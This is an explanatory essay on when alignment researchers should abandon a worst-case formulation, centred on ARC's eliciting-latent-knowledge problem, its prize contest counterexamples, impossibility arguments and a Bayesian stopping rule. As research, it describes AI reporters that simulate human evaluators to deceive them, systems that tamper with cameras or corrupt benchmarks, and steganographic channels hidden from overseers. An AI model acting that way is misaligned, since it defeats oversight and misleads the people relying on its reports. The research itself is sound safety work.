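# When to Stop Attacking a Worst-Case Alignment Problem and Adopt a Weaker One

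## What a worst-case alignment formulation is, and what stopping means

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Much of the work is empirical. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and adjust the training. Theorists ask whether a training method would keep working for systems far more capable than any that exist, which experiments cannot yet settle. To answer this, they first have to write down what would count as success. This statement, called a formulation, specifies what a method must achieve, in which situations, with what access to the AI system and with what resources.

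A worst-case formulation requires a method to work in every situation that researchers cannot rule out as implausible, whereas an average-case formulation requires it to work only on average, or with high probability, over a stated distribution of situations. Computer scientists use both. For example, quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, takes on the order of n log n steps to sort n items in random order, but its simplest version takes on the order of n² steps if the list is already sorted. That version is acceptable to a programmer who expects shuffled lists, but not to one whose lists may come from an attacker.

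### The standard and the reasons for it

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on worst-case alignment theory. ARC adopted the standard he set out in *My research methodology* (2021). He rejects a proposed training method as soon as he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or turns out to be uncompetitive. An AI system is "egregiously misaligned", in his usage, if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. An aligned method is competitive if it costs little more and performs little worse than the unaligned method it replaces. Without the competitiveness requirement, the problem could be solved trivially by building nothing powerful enough to do harm.

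A story of this kind is called a counterexample, or failure story, and it need not be likely. In a reply to a reader, Christiano said his bar for plausibility is low. He treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it contradicts itself or something known about the world. When he doubts a story, he adds more detail and checks whether it is still coherent.

In logical form, the researcher wants to establish that

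∃ method M, ∀ plausible situations s: M is aligned and competitive in s.

A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that programming languages researchers approach statements of this form with a counterexample-guided search. They keep a finite list of bad situations, look for a method that handles all of them, then look for a new situation that defeats the method and add it to the list. Neither search deals with both quantifiers at once. In ARC's version, the builder-breaker method, a builder proposes a method, a breaker describes a counterexample, and the builder either disputes it or proposes something else. One person often plays both roles.

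Christiano gives three reasons why aiming for the worst case, though a harder target, could make research easier. First, thinking of one story in which a method fails usually takes less time than finding out how the method behaves in practice, so researchers can get through many proposals quickly. Second, they can work with simple or extreme toy cases, since a method that must work everywhere must work there too. Third, a method that has survived a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working on future AI systems whose design nobody yet knows.

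Another commenter accepted only the point about future systems. The commenter argued that quick rejection is misleading because researchers eventually need an argument that covers all plausible stories, and methods that succeed on toy cases often fail on real ones. Christiano replied that no proposal was anywhere near surviving the toy cases, so iteration would stay fast for a while. That seems right for the early stage of a project. The reply is weaker once the easy counterexamples have run out and the breaker needs months to find the next one. Christiano counts feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach, but in 2021 he guessed that its odds of success were 25 to 50% and thought that was good enough to gamble on.

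### The SmartVault

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) illustrates this standard. The goal is to train a model to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building is full of sensors and actuators that its owners do not know how to operate, so an AI operates them.

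That system is built around a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted video scores well. Some action sequences score well because they fool the camera. For example, a thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. If the predictor forecasts the resulting video correctly, something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

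Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The naive way to train the reporter is to use only situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope it still answers honestly in situations people cannot follow.

The breaker's reply starts from a simplified picture of how the predictor might work. Suppose it reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows mark which variable depends on which, and suppose people reason with a different Bayes net of their own. Two quite different reporters would then do equally well in training:

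- The direct translator reads off the values in the predictor's net and translates them into the variables that people use. If the diamond is gone, it answers that the diamond is gone.
- The human simulator takes the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. If the video would fool a person, the answer is wrong.

The two reporters give identical answers on the training data, where people are never fooled, so nothing in the training signal favours honesty. If the labellers make even occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Showing that training could plausibly produce the human simulator is enough to reject the naive strategy, even without showing that it would.

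In the next round, the builder changes the data. One person operates the vault and deliberately stages tampering that would fool an onlooker, then labels the result truthfully. A reporter that simulates the onlooker now gets answers wrong, so training penalizes it. But the breaker can describe a better simulator. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software weaknesses to exploit, and the operator used the ninth. A reporter that checks all hundred, still reasoning entirely in human terms, would also pass the new training, but it would fail later on tampering that no human concept covers.

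To keep such arguments from turning into philosophy, Christiano and colleagues accept only clear-cut counterexamples. The question must be about something concrete, the answer must be plainly false, and there must be good reason to think the model "knew" better. For example, the model might correctly predict the consequences of an event but answer that the event didn't happen.

### The parts of a formulation

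The same authors give a compact statement of ELK in an appendix, which shows how much a formulation has to settle. They start from an ordinary model and its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. A solution is a modified architecture and training procedure that produce a model that can answer questions in natural language, subject to several conditions. The conditions are listed below by which of the four things that any formulation fixes they belong to, each with an example of how one might relax it.

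| Part | What ELK asks | A possible relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | Any plausible way in which training might shape the model's internal workings | Assume that the model's concepts match human ones |
| Requirement | The model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another | Ask only for a warning when the sensors are unreliable |
| Access | Researchers may redesign the model and its training, but have no reliable labels for situations that people cannot judge | Supply extra information about the particular model, which theorists call advice |
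| Cost | Training compute, running time and loss similar to those of the original model | Allow a much larger computing budget |

A worst-case formulation can cover a huge range of situations while requiring little of the model, as ELK deliberately does. The model does not have to explain concepts that people lack, or settle borderline cases such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced every piece. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation and think there is a good chance that it would be enough for safety, because people who can tell whether they are alive, healthy and undeceived can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. A small requirement therefore does not by itself show that researchers have retreated, since they may have chosen it at the outset as all they needed.

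### Four decisions

When a counterexample succeeds, researchers face a choice between four courses that are easy to confuse with one another:

- They can drop the method that failed. This is what happened to the naive strategy for the SmartVault, and the formulation of ELK stayed exactly as it was.
- They can continue with the same formulation and make another attempt, meaning one bounded effort, such as a month of work or one family of proposals.
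- They can weaken the formulation, that is, replace it with one that is easier to satisfy, through an added assumption, a smaller requirement, more access or an average-case goal. A larger cost allowance has the same effect.
- They can abandon the problem and work on something else.

Researchers stop work on a formulation when they weaken it or abandon the problem. Their fallback is what they would turn to if they stopped now, whether a weaker formulation or other work. A stopping rule is a condition under which they switch to the fallback, and they should preferably set it in advance.

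Confusing these courses does harm in both directions. An outsider who sees ten proposals for ELK fail may conclude that ARC has given up on ELK, or should, when only ten methods have been ruled out. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because researchers can unintentionally weaken a formulation by dismissing a counterexample without answering it.

Christiano's work on imitative generalization, a proposal to search only among models of the world that people can understand instead of the opaque ones that ordinary training finds, illustrates the difference between ruling out a failure story and weakening the formulation. He imagined an AI system that learned to simulate the world atom by atom, with no explicit link to the things people care about. He rejected this story because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. This left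 the formulation unchanged, since it never covered impossible situations. Rejecting the story because real neural networks probably do not learn such simulations would have weakened the formulation by excluding a possible situation. A version with a less detailed but still alien model raised the same difficulty, and he found no flaw in that one.

When every method looks doomed and no new idea comes, *My research methodology* recommends going back over the failure stories. If they conflict with some belief about the world on which alignment might reasonably depend, it recommends writing that belief down as an assumption. Its example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. Writing the assumption down lets others dispute or test it, which they couldn't do if the team just stopped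 mentioning the counterexample.

### Two acceptable endings

Christiano would accept two outcomes as success. In the better one, researchers find a precise method and cannot come up with any failure story for it despite trying hard. He thinks someone should then implement the method, though he does not regard the lack of a failure story as proof of safety. He expects the practical work that follows to be much larger than the theoretical work before it.

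Alternatively, if Christiano has a collection of stories about how particular methods fail, and no new methods, he tries to unify them into one story about why alignment could be impossible. He calls this "a second kind of 'victory condition'". For ELK, he and his colleagues describe this condition more concretely, as a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

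Showing that a worst-case formulation is unsatisfiable takes more than a long list of failures. After many rounds, the breaker has shown that each method on a finite list fails in some situation. He would need to show the same for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. A single situation that defeats every method would be a stronger result, and a more useful one, because people could then look for that situation in real systems or ask what would prevent it. In practice, the evidence will usually fall short of a proof, so deciding whether to stop will require judgment.

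Even so, an account of this sort makes stopping useful to later researchers. A team that can explain its failures leaves its successors a description of the obstacle and the extra assumptions that any working method would need. Without that explanation, they are left to wonder whether a cleverer team would have succeeded. The extra assumptions are the natural ones to adopt in a weaker formulation, and experimenters can use them to decide what to measure. Christiano hopes that work on a problem will end either in a solution or in a clear understanding of why it can't be solved. He bases this hope on theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he thinks people surprisingly often reach one or the other. The P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open, but even there theorists have proved results about why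 it is so hard to settle. He concedes that alignment is a less favourable case because its problem statement is far less precise.

A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) supplies the second ending for one part of ELK. The paper represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which, what the AI system observes before it answers, and what earns it reward. An evaluator rewards answers that agree with the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose these guesses are always correct during training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training strategy does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally on the training data. Then the strategy may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes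 follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all shifts in its environment simulates the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues extend the human simulator problem from the SmartVault example to a whole class of training strategies, and their theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. They also list premises that a solution would have to break. A training procedure that favours one capable system over another for some reason besides its behaviour would escape the theorem, and feedback drawn from the model's internal workings might too. The theorem does not address how often training would go wrong, so it does not rule out solving an average-case version of ELK. It also assumes that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, whereas Christiano and his co-authors saw the mismatch between human and machine concepts as a crucial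 part of the problem. A team that had spent a year trying to secure honesty through better feedback on answers alone would have good reason to end that line of attempts, but not yet to weaken ELK.

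## Working out what a run of counterexamples shows

A team whose proposals have all failed cannot tell why from the number of counterexamples. If the methods were poor, the team should look for better ones. If the counterexamples describe situations that could not arise, it should bring back the methods they ruled out. The team has a reason to adopt a weaker formulation only if no method can satisfy the current one.

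*My research methodology* describes a sequence of steps that helps separate these possibilities. The researcher first fills in the details of a failure story and checks them for contradictions. If the story holds up, the researcher looks for a new method, using the existing stories as a list of difficulties it must handle. If no new method comes to mind, the researcher goes over the stories again more thoroughly, then tries to merge them into a single story that defeats every method.

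In Christiano's first example, a system much like the SmartVault covertly gains influence and hacks the cameras. To test this story, he asks how the system would fool people. It might open a security hole by changing some configuration files, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He also asks why hacking would earn a higher rating. Perhaps the system's job was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupted the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

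He treats methods the same way. A proposal with no known failure may just be too vague to attack, so he makes it more precise, and its failures become easier to describe. If a vague proposal has gone a long time without a counterexample, that is therefore only weak evidence that anyone can satisfy the formulation.

Sometimes one counterexample rules out a whole family of methods. Iterated amplification trains AI assistants to help people judge the work of other AI systems. Debate, a closely related method, has AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In Christiano's counterexample to both, training searches through a vast number of candidates to find a model of the world. The search is too complex to break into pieces that an assistant or debater could handle, so nobody can check what the model implies about events off camera. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind competitors,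 and those who use it may pick a plan that hacks their cameras.

In a comment, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that people had raised narrower versions of this objection years earlier. One was the problem of translating between two languages with the help of people who each know only one of them. He asked what had finally made the failure convincing enough for Christiano to look for a different algorithm. Christiano replied that he could probably always have told some failure story about amplification, and that there is no clear distinction between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. If so, the number of methods that have failed depends partly on whether a big change counts as a new method.

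### A failure story that came back

Christiano's work on imitative generalization shows why an inconsistent story does not automatically clear the method. The method scores each human-comprehensible description of the world, z, by how plausible people find it and by how well they can predict the data with its help. In symbols, it looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + log P(data | z).

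Suppose z is a complete account of the atoms in the scene, and there is an easy way to read the video off it. Now add some further facts h, which explain which atoms make up the diamond and where it is. The score changes by

log P(h | z) + log P(data | z, h) − log P(data | z).

The first term is negative because adding an uncertain claim makes the whole description less probable. The other two terms cancel because z already predicts the data as well as possible. The search therefore leaves out h, even though h was the part people needed.

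As the previous section described, Christiano rejected this story as physically impossible, but a coarser version brought the difficulty back. It came back because the calculation requires z only to predict the data without using human concepts, not to describe every atom. The atom-level description was the impossible part of the story, and the failure did not depend on it.

Before reinstating a method, a team should list the premises the failure depends on and check whether the contradiction affects any of them. In this case it affected none, so Christiano went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization. The episode gave no evidence against the formulation. He thought the failure story broke the most obvious versions of the method, but he saw many ways to try to repair them.

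### The ELK prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the builder's role to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as it forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample.

ARC listed nine features of a world in which its existing strategies would fail. For example, translating the predictor's concepts into human ones could be arbitrarily complex and slow, while imitating a person could be much easier, and some tampering would leave no trace people could ever find. A new strategy had to work in a world with all nine features at once, or the entrant had to argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. ARC had thus already begun to merge its separate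 failure stories into one, and it was inviting outsiders to challenge that story as well as to propose methods.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 it had reserved for a strategy it had not considered, which had to either look sufficiently promising or require a new idea to break. The table lists the main families of proposals. The first two earned honorable mentions and the rest earned prizes.

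| Strategy | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same | The reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among worlds that fit the video |
| Penalize reporters that another model could use to predict people's beliefs | A human simulator has to contain a model of a person | A scrambled simulator whose parts nothing else can reuse |
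| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | Honest answers carry useful information | The reporter passes hidden information to the second AI |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering becomes too quick for the camera | A small change in the internal state, such as adding the word "not", can stand for a large change in the world |
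| Penalize reading many parts of the predictor | An honest reporter and a simulator need different parts | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the internal state before the reporter sees it | Compression could throw away what a simulator needs | The compressor does the simulating and passes on the result |
| Edit the internal state to change one answer, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | Honest answers should remain plausible together | The reporter reads the edit as a coded message and simulates a person who imagines that change |
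| Train a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Staying honest takes only a small update each time | The predictor adopts a new way of modelling the world, and adding a simulator for it is easier than adding a translation |
| Let the predictor delegate work to an AI that reasons in human terms | Delegation saves effort if the predictor describes the world truthfully | The predictor describes a fictional world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation it needs |

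The families in the post cover about 90% of the submissions. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had underestimated how much they would converge. Still, ARC gave prizes to proposals that it thought survived every counterexample listed so far, so about one proposal in six required the breaker to find a new counterexample.

These proportions are rough. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that eight of 25 entrants in the first round shared $70,000. ARC later acknowledged making many fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

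The counterexamples also varied in strength. For example, some proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI. The first counterexample to these was steganography, or hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The reporter could vary the wording of its answers without changing their meaning, and the second AI could learn to read the variations as a code. The reporter could also hide information in arbitrary answers to questions that people were unsure about. ARC thought these channels were essentially always available, so it gave only an honorable mention to proposals that steganography defeated.

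Other entrants closed the channels by stripping out everything except the meaning of an answer, or by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in its choice of one consistent imaginary world from the many that fit the video. For example, the reporter could encode the message in invented details about the far side of the moon, which don't affect anything in the vault. Excluding irrelevant questions removes that example, but the video also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera, which is relevant. ARC considered the breaker's new assumption a substantive additional pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes to the proposals that had forced it.

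ARC was even less sure of its counterexample to compression. The simplest version requires the compressor to list every possible world, and ARC did not know whether any feasible shortcut existed in general. It conceded that compression does seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder. Failures like this are weak evidence about the formulation, because a closer look at the counterexample might show that the method is still viable.

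A team should also check that each counterexample applies to the proposal it is meant to defeat. After the results came out, one entrant objected that the steganography counterexamples did not apply to one of their proposals, which trained a model to generate the predictor's internal state from questions and answers. During the exchange, the ARC researcher replying realized he had been looking at another submission by the same person. He then agreed that this proposal seemed more promising than the versions steganography defeats. He still expected a different counterexample to defeat it, but he had only an informal sketch of one.

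### Many failures with one cause

Many of these counterexamples have the same structure. The breaker starts with the human simulator and adds a small component that satisfies the builder's new condition. The result is still simpler and faster than honest translation, so training prefers it. If simulating a person costs S, the extra component costs k and honest translation costs T, the strategy fails whenever

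S + k < T.

In ARC's test cases, the breaker can make the gap between S and T as large as they like, so a condition cannot work if it adds only a limited amount to the resources the simulator needs. Choosing answers at random and scrambling the simulator both add only a limited amount.

The same reasoning defeats some proposals outside the table. One was to train on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. The model could instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is more careful than any in the training data but still fallible. Another was to train many reporters and keep those that agree, which doesn't help if training favours the same kind of simulator each time.

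Failures with a common cause are better evidence about a formulation than the same number of unrelated failures. If each method has its own flaw, the next method may have none, but a common cause gives reason to expect that methods nobody has submitted yet will fail too. It also indicates what a successful method would need. For ELK, that would be a condition that a simulator can meet only by using about as much computation as honest translation. ARC gave entrants similar advice. It suspected that better data would not be enough, and that the training objective would have to depend on the model's internal structure. It thought the most plausible surprise would be a reliable way to make gaming the objective computationally hard.

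The 197 proposals were not independent searches, because entrants all started from the same report and worked examples. Some of the convergence therefore reflects what they had read. The Alignment Research Center also wrote, when it announced the contest, that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. The number of proposals is therefore weak evidence of how much of the space remains unexplored. The number of families they fall into, perhaps two dozen on a generous count, is closer to the amount of evidence the contest produced.

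The other limit is that many of the counterexamples rest on one premise, that S is much smaller than T. A single discovery that refuted it would undo all of them, which couldn't happen if the failures were unrelated. The premise is open to question. In the hardest version of the problem, the "human" is a person helped by AI assistants through many rounds. ARC accepts that a simulator of that whole process might be too slow or complex, or might even answer every question correctly, but thinks showing this would take a new argument. A team in this position would learn more from looking for that argument, or trying to show that none exists, than from collecting more variations on the same methods.

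### Whether anyone showed that ELK is unsolvable

One pseudonymous contestant argued that ELK as stated has no solution. The argument uses a model even smaller than the SmartVault, with two variables. An "observable" is true when either a real or a fake diamond is present, and a "secret" is true when the diamond is fake. The AI can read both, but people can read only the observable, and the training data can contain only what people can know. The argument also assumes that nobody knows how the AI works inside.

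When the observable is true and the secret is false, the AI should say the diamond is there. But people see the same thing whether the diamond is real or fake, so they give both cases the same label. Training on these labels cannot favour an AI that uses the secret correctly over one that copies the observable. The contestant concluded that progress requires relaxing some assumption.

The reasoning is sound within this small model, because labels that don't depend on a fact cannot teach a system to report it. One reader replied that the model leaves out what makes ELK worth attempting. In the original problem, people can follow simple sequences of events but not complex ones, so a method might extrapolate from the simple to the complex. The small model has only two true-or-false values, so it has no structure to extrapolate from. Another reader agreed that the specification needed relaxing,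 but had taken this for granted and thought the contest was about finding interesting ways to relax it.

The contestant also treated the AI as a black box, whereas ELK lets researchers redesign the model and use its internal computation in training. The argument supports only the suspicion ARC had already published, that better data alone will not solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues make a related point far more carefully with the theorem described in the previous section, which applies to training strategies that are indifferent between optimal systems.

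*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022) is a more formal attempt at an impossibility result. Its title refers to the part of ELK that consists in matching a model's concepts to human ones. The essay defines a solution as a procedure that produces a reporter with two guarantees, starting from correct answers to easy questions and a predictor that does suitable internal computation:

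- The reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no.
- It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set, meaning the cases that people can judge for themselves.

Together the guarantees let researchers repeat the procedure using its own output. If the reporter answers yes in a new case, the answer must be right, so researchers can add that case to the training data, enlarge the easy set and run the procedure again. As long as they can always find a suitable predictor for the enlarged set, they can continue until the reporter answers every case correctly. A finite set of easy examples would then yield a reporter that applies human concepts correctly in situations no human has imagined.

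The essay argues that this is too good to be true, because extending a concept to a strange situation requires knowledge of what people value. In a reply to a reader, one author gave the example of a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its reversed body cannot use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm. It is hard to see how a system could learn this difference from examples that contained nothing about human values.

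This is an uncomfortable consequence, but it isn't a contradiction, and the essay openly reports that its authors found no formal impossibility result. Nor did they prove that the repeated process would converge. In the comments, readers found several places where the argument might break:

- One reader imagined a classifier that labels short Hungarian essays by whether they are about astrology. If an essay ends in a space, the improved classifier deletes the space and tries again. Every round handles slightly longer essays, so the improvement never stops, but the classifier only ever learns to ignore trailing spaces. In reply, the authors accepted that they might need a much stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases each time.
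- Another reader traced the surprising result to the assumption that a suitable predictor is always available, which seemed too strong and unnecessary for ELK.
- A third noticed that the set of cases changes during the argument. At first it contains only cases with clear answers. Later it includes cases where the meaning of the question depends on human values, and ELK deliberately excludes those.

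The first guarantee is also extremely strict. A reporter that makes one mistake in a thousand answers would almost certainly add a false label to the data within half a million rounds. The authors agreed that they would probably have to relax this guarantee. Even a completed proof would have ruled out only procedures that meet these guarantees, and ELK might have a solution that doesn't meet them.

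Whether an impossibility proof for a simplified problem carries over to the original depends on what the simplification changes. Christiano and colleagues defend their own simplification, a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, by arguing that some predictor might reason that way about at least part of the world. ELK therefore covers the simplified case, and a worst-case method has to handle it, so a proof that no permitted method can would apply to ELK itself. The pseudonymous contestant also reduced the solver's resources, by hiding the AI's internal workings and removing the structure of the data. *Implications of automated ontology identification* added requirements. Both changes make the problem harder than ELK, so an impossibility proof would not carry over without a further argument.

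### What each kind of evidence justifies

Researchers often describe quite different results by saying that "nothing works". It helps to ask which methods the result covers.

| Result | What the researchers know | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| No solution found | Each method they tried fails in some plausible situation | Dropping those methods and examining the premises that their counterexamples share |
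| Counterexample to a class | Every method with a certain property fails, including ones nobody has tried | Ending attempts within that class and looking for methods without the property |
| Impossibility proof | No method that the formulation permits can meet its requirements | Ending work on that formulation, and weakening it at one of the premises the proof uses |

A counterexample to a class of methods is useful only if the class is defined accurately. "Methods that add a penalty to the training objective" is too broad for the argument about how easily a simulator can satisfy a penalty, because the argument would not apply to a penalty that was hard enough to satisfy. "Methods whose penalty a simulator can easily satisfy" is accurate, but a team then has to show that its next idea belongs to this class before using the argument to dismiss it.

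An impossibility proof has the opposite weakness. It is conclusive about a mathematical statement, but that statement is a translation of an informal problem such as ELK, and the translation can be wrong. If the proof rests on a premise that the original problem doesn't contain, the right response is to look for methods that violate the premise, which doesn't require weakening the problem.

After the contest, ELK was still mostly in the first row of the table, with a partial result in the second. When a reader asked about progress, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not turned up anything like a core obstruction. That justified giving up on simple penalties, but not yet weakening ELK. ARC kept working on the problem with a different line of attack, which it later described as centred on the open mathematical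 question of how to formalize the presumption that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

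## Estimating what another attempt is worth

After the failures on ELK, a team in ARC's position still has to judge whether another attempt is likely to be worth the effort. No calculation can answer that precisely, because nobody can measure the inputs, but a short one shows which inputs matter and how much.

### The stopping calculation

The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the probability, before any work, that the formulation is solvable.
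- h is the chance that one attempt succeeds if the formulation is solvable.
- c is the cost of an attempt, including whatever the team loses by turning to its fallback later.
- V is the value of a solution.
- W is the value of the fallback.

Failure is certain if the formulation is unsolvable, and has probability 1 − h if it is solvable. By Bayes' rule, each failure therefore multiplies the odds of solvability by 1 − h. After n failures, the probability p_n that the formulation is solvable satisfies

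p_n / (1 − p_n) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − h)^n.

The next attempt succeeds with probability p_n × h, and success gives the team V instead of W. Another attempt is worth making as long as

p_n × h × (V − W) ≥ c.

Suppose that p = 0.4, h = 0.05, V − W = 100 and c = 1. These numbers and the later variations on them are illustrative. The team should continue while p_n is at least 1/(0.05 × 100) = 0.2.

| Failures so far | Probability that the formulation is solvable | Expected gain from the next attempt |
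|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 1.43 |
| 19 | 0.201 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.193 | 0.96 |

The team stops work after 20 failures, when it still gives the formulation almost one chance in five of being solvable. So it can reasonably stop without believing that the problem is impossible.

Over the whole plan, the team has a 26% chance of success and makes about 17 attempts on average, for an expected net gain of 8.5. Stopping after 15 failures would give 8.2 and stopping after 25 would give 8.1, so stopping five attempts too early or too late makes little difference. Continuing to 40 failures would reduce the expected gain to 3.9.

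Only the difference between V and W matters, and research on searching for hidden objects uses the same idea. Chew (1973), in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, considers an object that may be in an "unsearchable" location, where no amount of effort would find it, just as a research team's formulation may be unsolvable. Chew penalizes the searcher for giving up, and Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, points out that such a penalty is equivalent to adding the same amount to the reward for finding the object. Chew also noted that the best order of search for this problem was known, but the best stopping rule was not.

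The value of p should be the chance that a solution exists, not the team's chance of finding one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano puts the first at about 50%, based on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and gives odds of 25 to 50% for the second. A team that uses its overall chance of success as p counts the problem's difficulty twice, because h already includes it.

The effect of h is less obvious. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

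| Chance of success per attempt, h | Failures before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Not worth starting |
| 0.03 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 12 |

If h is very low, even the first attempt probably isn't worth the effort. If h is high, attempts are well worth making, but each failure is stronger evidence that no solution exists. Two teams could therefore both stop after a dozen or so failures, one because it has concluded that h is low and the other because it has concluded that there is probably no solution.

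### What failed attempts teach

So far we have counted a failed attempt as worth nothing, but in practice it may help the team make a better choice later. Ronald Howard introduced a way to estimate this benefit in 1966. As *The Value of Information in War* explains, his theory values information by the expected gain from the better decisions it makes possible. In the article's example, there is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs, say, $20, it is worth buying. With a perfect forecast, the suit's owner would buy it only if rain was coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth the $18 saved.

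By this definition, a lesson is worth something only if it could change what somebody does. An explanation of why every method fails would be worth something because it could help a team choose which assumption to add when it weakens the formulation. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing such an explanation, and a better choice of assumption is worth 5, the lessons from an attempt are worth 0.5 on average.

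The team then continues while

p_n × h × (V − W) + 0.5 ≥ 1.

Because the lessons from each attempt are worth half the effort it takes, the chance of a solution has to justify only the other half. This lowers the threshold for p_n from 0.2 to 0.1, so work stops after 35 failures instead of 20.

This assumes that researchers learn as much from the thirty-fifth failure as from the first. Many counterexamples in the ELK contest shared the same structure, and another one like them would change few decisions. If researchers stop learning from failures before the twentieth, the stopping point goes back to 20.

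If the lessons from failed attempts improve the fallback, they also reduce what the team would gain by solving the original formulation. Raising W by 0.5 after each failure, instead of counting the lessons as a separate benefit, lowers the stopping point from 35 to 32.

If a team values the lessons at 1 or more per attempt, it will never stop under the rule. It would then be working for the lessons, even if it never expected a solution. Researchers who enjoy a problem can easily overrate what they learn from it, so they should name the decision a lesson might change before giving the lesson a value.

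### Cheaper attempts

Lower costs have a larger effect. If an attempt costs 0.2 instead of 1 and yields no separate lessons, the threshold for p_n falls to 0.04 and work stops after 55 failures. The chance of success over the whole plan rises from 26% to 38%. All 55 attempts would cost 11, compared with 20 for the original plan, and the expected net gain rises from 8.5 to about 29.5.

If AI systems can draft proposals, search for counterexamples and check algebra, a formulation that a team dropped because attempts took too much work may be worth reopening. The old failures are still evidence that it can't be solved, but because each attempt now takes less work, a lower chance that it is solvable is enough to justify another. In the example, the formulation is 19% likely to be solvable after 20 failures, which is just below the old threshold and far above the new one.

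How much the threshold moves depends on how likely the smaller attempts are to succeed. Suppose AI help makes each attempt take a fifth of the effort but also makes it five times less likely to succeed, so that c = 0.2 and h = 0.01. The threshold is then back at 0.2, because the team has only divided the same effort into smaller attempts. Work stops after 98 failures, which take 19.6 units of effort in total, almost the same as before. The expected net gain is 8.3.

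The effort of checking proposals also limits how many attempts are worth making. If an AI system produces proposals with no effort, but a person needs 0.5 units of effort to check whether each one works, an attempt still takes 0.5 units. Work would then stop after 35 failures instead of 55.

### Why looking one attempt ahead is usually enough

The rule compares stopping now with making one more attempt and then stopping. This may seem short-sighted, because a team that makes one more attempt may go on to make ten.

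The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains when the one-step comparison is enough to decide whether to stop. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage, whatever happens. The chapter proves that the one-step rule is optimal for monotone problems with a fixed last stage, and extends the result to many without one, including those in which the possible reward is bounded and costs keep adding up.

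The stopping calculation meets these conditions. A success ends the work, and each failure lowers p_n, so each attempt is worth less than the one before but takes just as much work. If the twenty-first attempt is not worth making, the twenty-second is worth even less, since the team would reach it only after another failure, and planning several more attempts together would only increase the loss.

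The chapter's proofreading example works in the same way. Each reading has a cost, and so does each misprint left at the end. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each reading catches each remaining misprint with probability q, then after n readings the next one will catch λq(1 − q)^n misprints on average. The proofreader should stop when this number is at most the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a misprint. The proofreader can calculate the right number of readings before starting, just as the team in the example could have calculated that it would stop after 20 failures.

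The chapter also notes that, if an optimal rule exists, continuing is optimal whenever the one-step rule calls for it, even if the problem is not monotone. The one-step rule can therefore go wrong only by stopping too soon. Before stopping because of the rule, a team should look for reasons why a later attempt might be worth more than the next one.

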